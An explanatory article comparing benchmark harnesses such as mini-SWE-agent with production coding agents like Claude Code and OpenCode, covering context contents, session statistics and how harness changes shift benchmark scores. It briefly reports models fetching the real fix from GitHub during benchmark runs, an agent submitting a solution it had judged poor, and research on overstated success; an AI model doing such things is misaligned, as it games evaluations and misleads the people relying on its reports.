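# How Benchmark Harnesses Differ from Real Coding Agents, and What the Difference Does to the Results

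## What is a harness, and what does a typical benchmark harness contain?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It searches a codebase, runs commands, edits files and checks the result, often with little human help. The model itself only takes in text and puts out text, so an ordinary program around it assembles the input, carries out the commands the model writes and decides when to stop. Engineers call this program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold.

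Harnesses vary greatly in size. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are production harnesses, which developers use for daily work and which give the model long instructions, many tools and project rules. Researchers who want to compare models often choose a minimal harness, with a sentence or two of standing instructions, one tool and a single request. Most people who act on the resulting benchmark score will therefore use the model in a different harness from the one in which it was tested.

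### The agent loop

Models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks that the software turns into integers. A model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) defines the context window as the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together.

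A coding agent's context starts with a system prompt, meaning standing instructions from whoever runs the model, and a user message with the actual request. It usually also holds tool definitions. Each of these names a tool, describes what it does and lists its arguments; the one for Codex's shell tool, for example, has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a piece of structured text with the tool's name and the arguments filled in. The harness runs the tool and puts the output, the tool result, into the context. Then it calls the model again:

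```
context = system prompt + tool definitions + user message
loop:
    output = model(context)              # one step
    context = context + output
    if output has no tool call: stop, show output to the user
    result = run the tool call
    context = context + result
```

Real versions add error handling and limits but need few other changes. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) fits the main loop of Ark, a working research agent, into 18 lines of Python.

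The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the context at every step. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page on the loop behind Claude Code, gives an example that begins with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts.

| Step | What the model reads | What the model outputs | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool definitions, the request | A call to run the tests | Runs them; three fail |
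| 2 | All of the above, plus the first call and the report of three failures | A call to read auth.ts and its test file | Returns the text of both files |
| 3 | All of the above, plus the second call and the two files | An edit to auth.ts and a call to run the tests again | Makes the edit and runs the tests; all three pass |
| 4 | All of the above, plus the edit and the passing result | A short report of the fix, with no tool call | Stops and hands back to the user |

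At step 4, the model's context still contains the report of three failures and the faulty version of auth.ts, alongside newer results that contradict both. The old report and file version stay there unless the harness removes them.

The rereading adds up quickly. If the opening context has *b* tokens and each step adds *g* more, the model reads *b* + (*n* − 1)*g* tokens at step *n*, and *nb* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over a run of *n* steps. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 per step, it reads 51,000 tokens at the fiftieth step and about 1.3 million over all fifty. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by caching. If a new context begins with exactly the same tokens as the last one, the server reuses its earlier work, and Bolin writes that the cost of running the model then grows linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. The model's output still depends on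 the entire context, with or without caching.

### Steps and turns

A step is one call to the model, usually ending in a tool call. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before it returns control to the user. The auth.ts repair therefore took four steps and one turn. A session is a continuous conversation of one or more turns.

Published sources use these words differently. Bolin uses "turn" in the sense given here and notes that one turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's page uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, so the same repair takes four turns. A user who set Anthropic's "max turns" option to two would stop the agent before it edited anything. People who report an agent working for "hundreds of turns" often mean hundreds of steps after a single request.

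Runs of that length happen in minimal harnesses too. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) gave nine models a compiled program and its documentation and had them write source code that reproduces the program's behaviour. The average number of model calls per task ranged from 15 for GPT-5 mini to 475 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each run followed one opening request, so even the longest had a single turn.

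The distinction between steps and turns matters because they add different material to the context. More steps mostly add the agent's outputs and tool results, while more turns add messages from a person, who may correct the agent, change the goal or bring up something unrelated.

### What SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench ask for

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real issues on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code and bug reports. The agent gets the project's code and the text of the issue, and has to change the code to resolve it. Grading, as Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position*, uses two sets of tests, both derived from the change with which the project's developers closed the issue. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and have to pass after the agent's change. The PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass and have to keep passing,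 which catches repairs that break something else. The agent is not shown which tests are in either set while it works. A task counts as resolved only if both conditions hold, and the headline score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks. Many published scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks selected by human reviewers. Gorinova and colleagues note that OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer and longer-horizon version, instead. They also object to the grading, because tests written for one repair tend to depend on its function names and signatures, so an agent that fixes the bug with a different interface can fail.

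Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. The same paper describes each task as having an instruction in English, a sandboxed environment (an isolated system that keeps the agent from damaging anything outside it) and hidden tests. The agent inspects files, runs commands, debugs failures and edits code or configuration. Tasks typically take between one and twenty minutes.

Both benchmarks grade the state the agent leaves the system in. An agent that ignored a project's conventions or described its work inaccurately still gets full marks if the tests pass.

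### mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness

The main SWE-bench leaderboard lists many kinds of systems, from simple agent loops to ones that make several attempts at a task and review them. To compare models rather than systems, the SWE-bench team also keeps a leaderboard called Bash Only, where every model attempts the 500 Verified tasks in the same small harness, mini-SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues also chose mini-SWE-agent for ProgramBench, partly because other benchmarks already use it as a baseline.

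According to the PyPI page *Mini SWE Agent*, the core of version 2 is about 100 lines of Python. The model's only tool is bash, the standard command line on Linux, so it reads, searches and edits files with shell commands. Each command runs in a fresh process, so changing directory in one command has no effect on the next. The harness appends every model output and command result to the history and never alters earlier entries, so the trajectory, meaning the full record of a run, is exactly what the model reads. Valente's Ark, another small harness, instead sends the model only the four most recent steps, with a short summary of which files the agent has read and what it has searched for.

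mini-SWE-agent has a short system prompt, though people often describe this kind of setup as having "no system prompt", and its length has changed over time. In the code and settings that the SWE-bench (2025) team published in August 2025, the bare program had a nine-word system prompt. The configuration for SWE-bench replaced it with five sentences and a format example, mostly about how to lay out a response, with some reasoning first and then exactly one block of code containing one command. By October 2026 the stock prompt for SWE-bench had shrunk to one sentence of sixteen words, which casts the model as a helpful assistant able to "interact with a computer shell to solve programming tasks". *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) prints this prompt, and the same sentence appears in the prompt appendix of *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a paper on self-improving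 coding agents. The prompt probably shrank because newer versions take commands as tool calls, which leaves fewer formatting rules to explain.

Most of the instructions are in the user message rather than the system prompt. In the 2025 configuration, the user message contains the GitHub issue and several hundred words of guidance. The guidance includes an instruction to leave tests and configuration files alone, a recommended order of work (read the code, reproduce the problem, edit, verify, try edge cases), examples of useful commands and directions for submitting. A word count of the system prompt alone therefore understates how much guidance the model gets. The placement may also matter, because OpenAI's interface, as Bolin describes it, gives system messages a higher priority than user messages.

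The history is "unedited" only in the sense that the harness never changes what the model has already read. If a command printed 10,000 characters or more, the 2025 version kept the first and last 5,000, dropped the middle and added a warning that the output was too long, all before the result entered the history. The model can therefore miss part of a file it tried to read. Dang and colleagues, who were testing whether agents follow a project's contribution rules, had to exempt their rules file from the cut because the harness would otherwise have removed the middle of it.

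The harness also sends the model a few messages. It notifies the model when a command runs too long, and the 2025 version sends an error message and continues the loop when an output contains no command. In Codex and Claude Code, by contrast, an output without a tool call ends the turn and the user can reply. mini-SWE-agent has no user to consult, so a model that stops to ask what the issue means gets a reminder about formatting. The run ends when the model submits its work or hits a limit, which for the 2025 leaderboard was 250 steps or $3 per task. The SWE-bench team found that most models that solved a task needed far fewer than 50 steps and that GPT-5 gained little after step 30, while failed attempts tended to run longer.

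Models can score high even in a harness this simple. Its developers advertise more than 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and Dang and colleagues recorded 93.4 percent with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their runs used a modified task prompt and allowed internet access, which may have helped, since the original repairs are public.

### Task, model and harness

A benchmark result depends on the task, the model and the harness, each of which an experimenter can hold fixed or vary. The task includes the instruction, the starting files and the grading. The model includes its settings, such as how much reasoning it does before it answers. The harness includes the prompts around the task, the tools, the handling of the history and the rules for stopping. Some conditions, such as computing resources and time limits, don't fit neatly into any of the three. Yang and colleagues gave every run 20 processor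 cores, 60 gigabytes of memory and six hours, and tighter limits could have changed the results even with the same task, model and harness.

The Bash Only leaderboard compares models on the same tasks in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, so it is a reasonable guide to which model does better in that harness. The rankings can't be used to tell whether the order would be the same in Codex or Claude Code, because none of the entries ran in either.

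Scores from different sources often come from setups that differ in more than one way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its announcement reported a SWE-bench result from a system called Agentless, which proposes many one-shot edits and selects the best. The SWE-bench team then ran GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, where the model works step by step, and warned readers that the two were different evaluations. If a reader compared OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 with a competitor's Bash Only score, which comes from mini-SWE-agent, both the model and the harness would differ, and the reader couldn't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

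Measuring the effect of the harness requires keeping the tasks and the model fixed and changing only the harness. Even then, several things change at once, because a harness has many parts. Dang and colleagues ran four models on the same 500 tasks in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, a larger open-source harness. They gave both harnesses the same paragraphs about project rules, but each kept its own system prompt, its own tools and most of its own task prompt. The OpenHands prompt sets out eight detailed phases of work, while mini-SWE-agent's gives a short list. A gap in results between two such harnesses would show that the harness matters, but not which of these differences caused the gap.

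## What does a real coding session contain that a benchmark run does not?

In a production harness, the model usually reads thousands of tokens of other text before it reaches the developer's request. As the session goes on, it also reads text that a benchmark run has no source for, such as corrections from a person, output from a team's own scripts, and notes the agent wrote on another day.

### What the harness sends before the first word

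*Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* (2026) compares Claude Code with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and pi, an agent designed to have very few tools and instructions. In May 2026, a developer gave all three harnesses the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same five-word request to say hello and nothing else. The developer removed optional add-ons, used a project folder containing only a short AGENTS.md file, and logged everything each harness sent. The table compares the results with mini-SWE-agent's settings for SWE-bench.

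| Part of the opening context | Claude Code | OpenCode | pi | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | About 6,600 tokens | About 2,400 | About 900 | 16 words |
| Tool definitions | About 18,900 (27 tools) | About 9,700 (12 tools) | About 1,100 (5 tools) | 1 tool |
| User message | About 1,000, nearly all of it from the harness | About 7 | About 7 | The GitHub issue and several hundred words of guidance |
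| Logged total | 28,407 | 12,374 | 2,768 | No count |

The figures for the parts are estimated from character counts, at about four characters per token, so they add up to less than the logged totals. For mini-SWE-agent, everything except the issue probably comes to about a thousand tokens. People use Pi for daily work, and its figure isn't much higher, so a production harness can be nearly as light as a benchmark one.

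Tool definitions take up about two-thirds of Claude Code's opening context and more than three-quarters of OpenCode's. Much of that text consists of rules. Claude Code's description of its bash tool is 10,637 characters long, OpenCode's is 9,936 and pi's is 248. The two longer ones include a safety protocol for Git, the program that records a project's versions. Claude Code's protocol, for example, forbids the model to change Git's settings, skip the project's automatic checks or force its changes onto the main branch. Pi's description explains what the tool returns and where it cuts long output, but has no such rules.

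A researcher might want to know whether a model will run destructive Git commands. Claude Code's instructions explicitly prohibit them, while those in pi or mini-SWE-agent may not mention them. The developer who compared these tools argues that the long descriptions make agents safer. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because it includes no real coding work.

Cost is a poor guide to how much the model reads. The provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, but pi's request was too short to be cached, since caching for this model starts at 4,096 tokens. The developer calculated that resending the opening context on a later turn would cost about $0.0031 in both Claude Code and pi, although Claude Code sends ten times as many tokens.

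### Instructions, project rules and memory

Claude Code assembles its system prompt from sections, some always present and others dependent on conditions such as whether the folder is a Git repository, which tools are available and whether the memory feature is on. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a capture from 9 December 2025, comes from a session inside the editor VS Code, so it includes a section on how to format links for that editor. It ends with a snapshot of the project's Git status and a warning that the snapshot will not update during the conversation, so the snapshot is out of date once the agent commits a change.

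Most of the December prompt is about how to work. It asks for short answers without emojis, a to-do list to track tasks and no estimates of how long work will take. The model should read code before proposing changes, fix any security holes it notices in its own work and add no features beyond the request. Another section tells it to "prioritize technical accuracy and truthfulness over validating the user's beliefs". The paragraph on security testing appears twice, word for word, and several passages repeat the to-do list instruction. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* attributes such repetition to the needs of earlier models and now favours simpler descriptions.

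Several of these instructions address behaviour that evaluators often measure, such as flattering users or adding features nobody requested. A test in a minimal harness measures whether the model does these things by default. In Claude Code, the same model has standing instructions against both, so its behaviour there is a response to different input, whether or not it follows them.

A developer can add more rules in repository instruction files. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive page that walks through an imaginary Claude Code session, allots 320 tokens to a file of personal preferences and 1,800 to the project's CLAUDE.md. It advises developers to keep the project file under 200 lines, but real files can be much longer. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a 108,000-line multiplayer game system built with Claude Code. The instruction file that every session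 loaded had about 100 lines in the first ten days and later grew to about 660. Another 34 documents held details of individual subsystems for agents to look up when needed.

Harnesses also differ in where they put these files. In the May 2026 requests, OpenCode and pi put AGENTS.md in the system prompt, while Claude Code put it in the user message, inside a system reminder beside the user's request.

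Memory adds notes from earlier sessions to a real coding session. Claude Code can load up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes in which the model has recorded build commands, recurring patterns and past mistakes. SWE-bench tasks have no earlier sessions, so each run starts without such notes. A wrong note could mislead a production agent at the start of every new session, and a benchmark that starts without notes can't measure that effect.

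### Why counts for Claude Code disagree

Published figures for Claude Code's overhead range from about 4,000 tokens to more than 65,000. Sources include the May 2026 log, Anthropic's page, Portkey's *The Harness Tax*, a Systima AI test summarised by Eden AI, and a log of one developer's setup in Pocock's *How To Kill The Bloat In Claude Code's System Prompt*.

| Source | Date | Tokens | What the count covers |
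|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Undated | 4,200 | The system prompt alone, in an illustrative session |
| Anthropic | Undated | 7,850 | The system prompt, memory, environment details, names of outside tools, skill descriptions and two instruction files, with no entry for built-in tool definitions |
| Portkey | Undated | About 27,000 | A logged request in a test that opened with "hey" |
| *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* | May 2026 | 28,407 | The whole first request, with 27 tools and no add-ons |
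| Eden AI, on Systima's test | July 2026 | About 33,000 | The system prompt, tool definitions and other text from the harness |
| Pocock | July 2026 or earlier | 65,538 | A whole request in one developer's setup, with 69 tools |

The smallest numbers leave out the built-in tools, which were the largest item in the May log. The three counts between 27,000 and 33,000 cover roughly the same things. Pocock's setup had 69 tools whose definitions filled 154,946 bytes, or very roughly 39,000 tokens. One tool, for running several agents at once, took about 5,300 tokens. Pocock reports saving tens of thousands of tokens per turn by switching off features and individual tools.

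In the online discussion with systima (2026), a reader quoted the test's own note that a local gateway added roughly 6,200 tokens to each request. Systima's published totals probably exclude these tokens, because subtracting them from its count of about 7,000 for OpenCode would leave too few for a system prompt and a set of tools. The OpenCode count is well below the 12,374 tokens in the May log. Systima used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and perhaps a different version of OpenCode, and either could explain the difference.

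Some older estimates of the opening context are high because they include tool definitions loaded through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. In August 2025, Willison (2025) cited an estimate that connecting GitHub's MCP server alone added 93 tools and 55,000 tokens. Claude Code now defers these definitions by default. It lists only the tools' names, which take up 120 tokens in Anthropic's illustration, and the model searches for a full definition when it needs one. Two developers with the same outside services connected could therefore have opening contexts of very different sizes, depending on their Claude Code version and one setting.

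A result for "Claude Code" is hard to interpret without the version, the model, the connected tools and the instruction files. The safest way to record these is to log the requests sent to the model.

### How thirteen open-source agents differ

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version, on 12 dimensions. The agents include OpenCode, Codex, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, but not Claude Code, because Anthropic distributes it without source code. Rombaut did the analysis alone, using language models to help trace the code, and checked the observations against the source.

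The number of tools defined ranges from 0 in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, though a typical Moatless session uses about 15. Codex has more than 20. Aider has none because the user chooses the files and the model writes its edits as text for the harness to apply. The counts exaggerate the difference in what agents can do, since mini-SWE-agent covers the same basic actions with bash alone, but they do affect how much text the model reads and how it has to express an action. Codex rebuilds its list of tools before every call to the model, so the count can change during a session, while mini-SWE-agent's list stays the same.

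Rombaut found seven ways of dealing with a history that is outgrowing the context window, counting the absence of any mechanism as one.

| Strategy | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | mini-SWE-agent | The history grows until the run fails |
| Truncation by rule | SWE-agent | The harness keeps the first and most recent tool results and leaves out the rest |
| Separate histories | Prometheus | Each stage of the work has its own messages, which the harness clears before a retry |
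| Selection within a budget | Moatless Tools | The harness includes the newest material first, up to a token limit |
| Automatic summary | Codex, OpenCode | A model summarises the history when it reaches a set length |
| Summary with a check | Gemini CLI | After the summary, the model checks whether important information is missing |
| Summary at the model's request | Cline | The model decides when to summarise |

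In a long OpenCode session, the model can end up working from a summary of the early conversation, which never happens in mini-SWE-agent.

Whether an agent keeps memory between sessions tends to depend on what it was built for. SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover, mini-SWE-agent and DARS-Agent were built for benchmarks and keep nothing between runs. All five interactive agents in the set carry something over, though for Aider this is mostly settings that the user wrote. Codex runs a separate background process that extracts memories from recent sessions and merges them.

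In several interactive agents, a user or a second model may also have to approve a tool call before it runs. OpenCode can ask the user to allow a call once, allow it always or reject it. In Codex, a second model rates the risk of each call from 0 to 100, and the harness blocks calls that score above 80. The agent may therefore have to continue after a refusal, which never happens when a harness runs every command.

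Rombaut measured no performance. The taxonomy gives experimenters a list of variables to hold fixed, but it can't tell them which ones affect results.

### What accumulates during a session

Anthropic's example session shows how the context grows after the start. The user asks Claude Code to fix a login bug. The agent reads four files (6,900 tokens), searches the code, edits two files and runs the tests. Reading the files also loads two more sets of project rules, which apply only to certain folders or file types. After each edit, a hook (a script the user has set to run at certain moments) tidies the formatting and adds a short report to the context.

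The user then asks for help with session timeouts and tells the agent to use a subagent, a second instance of the model with its own context. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens of results. After the user runs a shell command and calls up prepared instructions for committing the work, the main context holds about 22,200 tokens, of which the user's two typed requests make up 85. Anthropic invented these numbers, but the user's own words were also a tiny share of the logged requests.

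Some of these extras are common in real logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and published the records with their code on GitHub. About 69 percent of the data comes from Claude Code. In 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, and in 28 percent it used a skill, a package of instructions that the model loads on demand.

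Shell commands make up about 46 percent of tool calls in real sessions, and tools for reading, searching, editing and writing files bring the total to roughly 85 percent. An agent with only bash can do all of this, so a minimal harness covers most of the actions agents take in practice. It mainly leaves out the text that surrounds those actions, along with less frequent actions such as delegating work or asking the user a question.

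People also change the code while the agent works on it. In 34 percent of SWE-chat sessions, the developer and the agent both wrote part of the committed code. In 41 percent, the agent wrote nearly all of it. In the remaining 25 percent, the agent wrote none of it and helped with tasks such as explaining code or finding bugs. SWE-bench could not grade those sessions, because it runs its tests on code the agent has written.

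### How long real sessions are

As of September 2026, SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions, more than 229,000 user prompts and 1,996,558 tool calls. The average session has about 13 prompts and 111 tool calls, or nearly nine calls per prompt. A few very long sessions can raise these averages, but with a mean of 111 tool calls, at most one session in nine can have had 1,000 or more.

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) analysed a sample of 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used the coding agent in JetBrains' code editors. The user sent only one message in 50.9 percent of sessions. The 75th percentile was three messages and the 90th was eight.

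| | SWE-chat | JetBrains | Vasilopoulos's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Almost 18,000 | 4,782 | 283 |
| User messages | More than 229,000 | About 14,000 | 2,801 |
| Mean messages per session | About 13 | About 3 | About 10 |
| Median messages per session | At least 3 | 1 | Not reported |
| Sessions with three or more messages | 70 percent of a sample of 1,000 | 33 percent | Not reported |

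Slinko and colleagues classified 1,000 SWE-chat sessions and found at least three user messages in 698 of them, which puts SWE-chat's median at three or more.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who was sampled and how their sessions were collected. SWE-chat has only 589 contributors, who average about 30 sessions each. They are early adopters of a new tool who work on public code, and the logging company's own repository supplies 16 percent of all sessions. A session enters the dataset only through a commit, so Baumann and colleagues warn that work a user abandoned entirely may be missing. Quick questions that led to no commit are probably underrepresented too. The JetBrains sample covers everyday use of an agent inside an editor, including greetings and questions about the product, which tend to be short.

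The makeup of SWE-chat also changed quickly between the April and September 2026 releases. It grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 to 69 percent. The share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44 to 59 percent. Better agents and the change in contributors may each explain part of that rise.

In the JetBrains data, very long conversations are a minority of sessions, at least inside an editor, but a much larger share of the work. About 10,000 of the roughly 14,000 messages, or seven in ten, came from sessions with three or more messages. Single-message sessions contributed about 2,400 and two-message sessions about 1,500. A benchmark would need about half its tasks to be single-turn to represent the typical session, but mostly multi-turn tasks to represent the typical user message.

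Neither way of counting measures how long the context was. Slinko and colleagues had only the users' messages, not the agent's steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 model calls per ProgramBench task, far more than the 111 tool calls in the average SWE-chat session, so a benchmark run can have more steps than most real sessions but fewer turns.

Most turns in practice seem to be short. Among Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and 90 percent finished in under a minute and a half, though the longest 0.1 percent ran for 55 minutes or more. The averages were much higher, at 6.3 minutes for requests to write or change code and 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test it. A small number of very long turns may have raised the averages above the median, or the averages may cover a different set of sessions.

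### What users write and how they respond

A SWE-bench issue usually states the goal, background and constraints in one report. People at work write much less. The first message of a JetBrains session averaged 30.7 words, and later ones averaged between 16 and 19. In Vasilopoulos's project, more than 80 percent of prompts had 100 words or fewer. Vasilopoulos connects this with the long instruction file, which already put the project's rules in the context and so left less to explain. When requests are short, the agent has to work out more from the code, the earlier conversation and the project's rules.

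Real sessions also contain different kinds of requests. Slinko and colleagues had a language model sort the JetBrains messages and the SWE-Bench Pro tasks into 16 types. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8 percent of the benchmark's tasks but only 44.8 percent of the JetBrains messages. The rest of the messages included requests to explain code, plan a change, review work or run something, and users often moved from one type to another within a session. When three models classified the same messages, pairs of models agreed about 76 percent of the time on average, which makes the finer divisions uncertain but is not enough disagreement to explain the gap between 94 and 45 percent.

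Baumann and colleagues used different categories and found that requests to understand existing code were the most common specific type, at 18.2 percent. Git work followed at 12.6 percent, then new code and debugging at 12.1 percent each. Almost a third of prompts fell under "other", partly because the classifier read each prompt without the conversation before it. A message such as "yes, do the second one" is hard to classify without the earlier messages, which an agent in the session would have.

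Perhaps the biggest difference is that a real session has a user who reacts to the agent's work. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. After another 45.7 percent, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, stopped it when it began running installation commands, and repeated the request word for word. In another, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections. The model's context in such sessions contains failed attempts and the user's objections to them. SWE-bench tasks start without either, and no user responds during the run.

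The figure of about one-half is rough because a small language model labelled the messages, and its pushback labels matched the human ones in 79 of 100 test cases. The definition also includes users who changed their minds, so pushback doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. Another model still rated most sessions as reasonably successful, giving 87.5 percent of them at least 50 out of 100. The agents rarely checked with users before going ahead, and Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

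Other groups have since used the logs to build multi-turn benchmarks with simulated users and to look for misbehaviour such as overstated success.

### A proposal to match benchmarks to their users

Slinko and colleagues also applied their classifier to long sessions from SWE-chat and two other public collections. The mixture of requests differed between collections. In SWE-chat, planning and requests to run things dominated. They conclude that no single benchmark can be realistic for everyone. Benchmark developers should name their intended users, measure how those users work and shape the tasks to match.

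The SWE-TaskFlow method keeps the code and final tests of an existing benchmark and changes only the user's messages. A language model splits a written issue into three messages that together preserve every requirement. The method can also insert up to three questions about how the project's code behaves. Each question has a hidden reference answer and is accepted only if a script finds evidence for that answer in the code.

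To measure how close the result comes to real sessions, they compare three distributions: the number of messages per session, the types of request and the transitions from one type to the next. For each they compute

*S* = 1 − JSD(*P*, *Q*),

where *P* describes the target users and *Q* the benchmark. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and, in the base-2 form they use, 1 when they have nothing in common. The overall score is 100 times the cube root of the product of the three *S* values, so a complete mismatch on any one of them gives a score of zero.

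Unmodified SWE-Bench Pro tasks score zero for similarity to real JetBrains sessions. Splitting the issues raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions with the best placement raises it to 77.8. The zero depends on Slinko and colleagues' choice to compare the tasks only with sessions of three or more messages, which a one-message task can't resemble in length. Half of all the JetBrains sessions had one message, so the original format would have scored above zero against the full sample.

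The experiment tested the method on 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with four models. Delivering an issue in three parts roughly doubled the agent's cost. The share of tasks solved rose for some models and fell for others, but most of these changes were no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same setup. The experiment used three runs per condition and no significance tests, so it could have missed a small effect on success. The models answered between 69.8 and 83.0 percent of the inserted questions correctly, which is a separate measure of skill.

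All the runs used mini-SWE-agent, so the models received more realistic sequences of requests but not the instructions, tools or project rules of a production harness. The messages were also fixed before each run began. This lets researchers repeat a test exactly, but the messages couldn't include replies to mistakes the agent had just made, which users in SWE-chat often wrote.

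## How much does the score change when only the harness changes?

Replacing one working harness with another, while keeping the model and tasks the same, usually changes the share of coding tasks solved by a few percentage points. Some published gaps are larger than 20 points. When researchers have traced a large gap, the cause has often been a time limit, a fault in the connection between the model and the harness, or the way entries reached a leaderboard.

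### A harness swap compared with a rerun

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next in the same harness, because a language model's output varies from run to run. A score gap between two harnesses therefore means little without the gap between two runs of one harness for comparison. Liu and Han (2026) made that comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?* with seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They split SWE-bench Verified into 45 hard tasks, which annotators had judged would take more than an hour, and 445 others that they could score. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the larger set. The agents had no internet access, because in earlier runs with access the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts.

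On the hard tasks, two runs of the same model typically disagreed on 13 percent of tasks, whether they used the same harness or different ones. Two different models in the same harness disagreed on 26 percent. On the larger set, Claude Code averaged 0.2 points more than mini-SWE-agent over the four models, with a 90 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fits the data) from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent, so the extra text made no detectable difference to average success.

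The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the 391 easier tasks that it completed in all three harnesses, it solved 95.1 percent in Claude Code, 93.1 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4 percent in OpenCode. Claude Code's lead of about two points was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Scores this high also leave little room for a better harness to improve them.

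Liu and Han did find real harness effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower on the larger set than the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a cap on the length of a single response. When the model hit the cap, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the cap failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

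Results for the same model show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap when that run was tested alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Changing parts of one harness also had little effect. Liu and Han tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without its shell, and in a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its normal result on the 45 hard tasks.

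### METR's comparison of time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's ability as a time horizon. Its researchers measure how long each task takes a skilled person, fit a curve of the model's success rate against that time, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

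METR normally uses two general harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop of action and result. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has other instances of the model rate them, and carries out the best. In February 2026 METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. To estimate the uncertainty, it recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results (the bootstrap method). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, which is nearly even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

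These percentages show which harness is probably ahead but not by how much, so the harnesses in either pair could still differ moderately. To check whether the token limit was holding back Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, METR raised it from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. METR also warned that its adaptations of the two products were still rough.

Some of the behaviour METR saw seems to come from running interactive products without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report and an offer, such as to commit the changes to Git, though no user was there to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user might have caught the problem and asked for another attempt. None of the comparisons in this section includes a user who responds to the agent's work, so they can't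 measure how much user feedback helps a production harness.

### How large a gap chance can produce

The research institute imec ran three harnesses with their default settings on 64 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* gives these results:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33 of 64 | 31 of 64 | 28 of 64 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 of 64 | 33 of 64 | 32 of 64 |

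The largest gap is five tasks, or 7.8 points. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If an agent solves half of 64 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/64), or 6.25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is 8.8 points.

This overstates the noise in a harness comparison, because both harnesses attempted the same tasks and a hard task is hard for both. In a paired comparison, only the tasks with different outcomes affect the difference in scores. If they make up a share *d* of the *n* tasks and the gap is small, the standard error of the difference is about √(*d*/*n*). The table uses 13 percent for *d*, the figure from Liu and Han's reruns on hard tasks.

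| Tasks, one attempt each | Standard error of the difference | Gap that chance exceeds about 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5.4 points | 10.5 points |
| 64 | 4.5 points | 8.8 points |
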